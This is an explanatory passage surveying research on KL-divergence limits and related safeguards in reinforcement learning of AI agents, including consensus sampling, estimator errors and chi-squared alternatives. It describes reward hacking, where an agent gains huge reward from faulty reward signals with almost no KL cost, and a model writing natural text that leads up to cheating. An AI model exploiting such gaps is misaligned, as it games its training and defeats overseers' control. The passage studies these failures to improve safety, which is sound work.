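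In a forum discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argues that rewards can extend further than behaviour, since someone could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. This is a serious problem for goals like brain emulation, because if success needs actions that are hundreds of bits away from anything people would do, a limit loose enough to allow them may also allow the agent to switch to a drastic policy. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection, and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

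They could not test the remedy, because nobody knew how to approximate the cautious imitator with a large neural network. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a related method that works with existing models. The method draws an answer from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also give it a high probability. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. If at least s of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. For example, if those models give unsafe answers one time in a million and R is 100, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000.

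With s = 1, this method follows the lowest probability among the models, as the cautious imitator does. Its guarantee doesn't require a perfect model of anyone, but it covers only one answer at a time, and even harmless models may agree so little that the method rarely answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar worst-case rule to combine models trained on separate sets of human preferences. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of asking. It shows that an agent with a mentor can learn both safely and effectively even when some mistakes are permanent, provided it can apply what it learns to similar situations. None of this work tests a reward-seeking agent against a cautious imitator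 of people, which the remedy needs.

### KL limits in current training

In practice, developers often use looser KL limits than the theory assumes. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that a model trained without a KL penalty improved more on mathematics problems than one trained with it, because the penalty discourages steps to which the base assigns low probability, including useful new ones. The penalty also helped keep the model's answers factual and its confidence accurate. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base with a recent version of the agent.

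Replacing the base can greatly reduce the number of bits needed for a large change. Suppose the original base gives a behaviour a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Going straight to certainty takes 30 bits, but raising the probability to 1 in 32 takes less than one. If the agent then becomes the new base, going from 1 in 32 to certainty takes five bits, so the agent never has to move more than five bits from its current base. Training still has to find the behaviour first, which is unlikely at one in a billion.

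The penalty may also fail to do what its formula implies. Developers estimate it from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common ways of estimating it produce training updates that are wrong on average. One of them has no average effect on training. Correct versions produced better models, both on the kind of task used in training and on others.

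A KL limit can fail even if no drastic policy has a short description. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are not very rare, an agent can get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Suppose the base gives a worthless answer about one time in a million, and that answer wrongly receives a reward of 1,000,000. Raising its frequency to one in 1,000 adds about 1,000 to the average reward and less than a hundredth of a bit to the KL divergence. The errors in the two open reward models they tested did not seem to be heavy-tailed, but those in future models might be.

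A forum reply in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural, and that a model could still write beautiful paragraphs that lead up to cheating. This fits the silent teacher, whose later replies incur almost no penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction, and proposes blocking changes where the reward is unreliable instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses cautious reward estimates, and in its tests the agents then did better without a KL penalty.

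*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different measure of distance, the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. The paper applies it to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model, limiting this divergence prevented more of the damage from faulty rewards than the usual limit did.

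If the imitator gives a policy 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the agent gives it, the KL divergence is Δ bits, but the chi-squared divergence is 2^Δ − 1. A switch of 60 bits would have a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹⁸, and each extra bit of description would double it. If the bound in the theorem is close to the true value, a chi-squared limit on whole sequences of actions could block switches that a KL limit allows. It would also restrict useful departures from human behaviour just as much.
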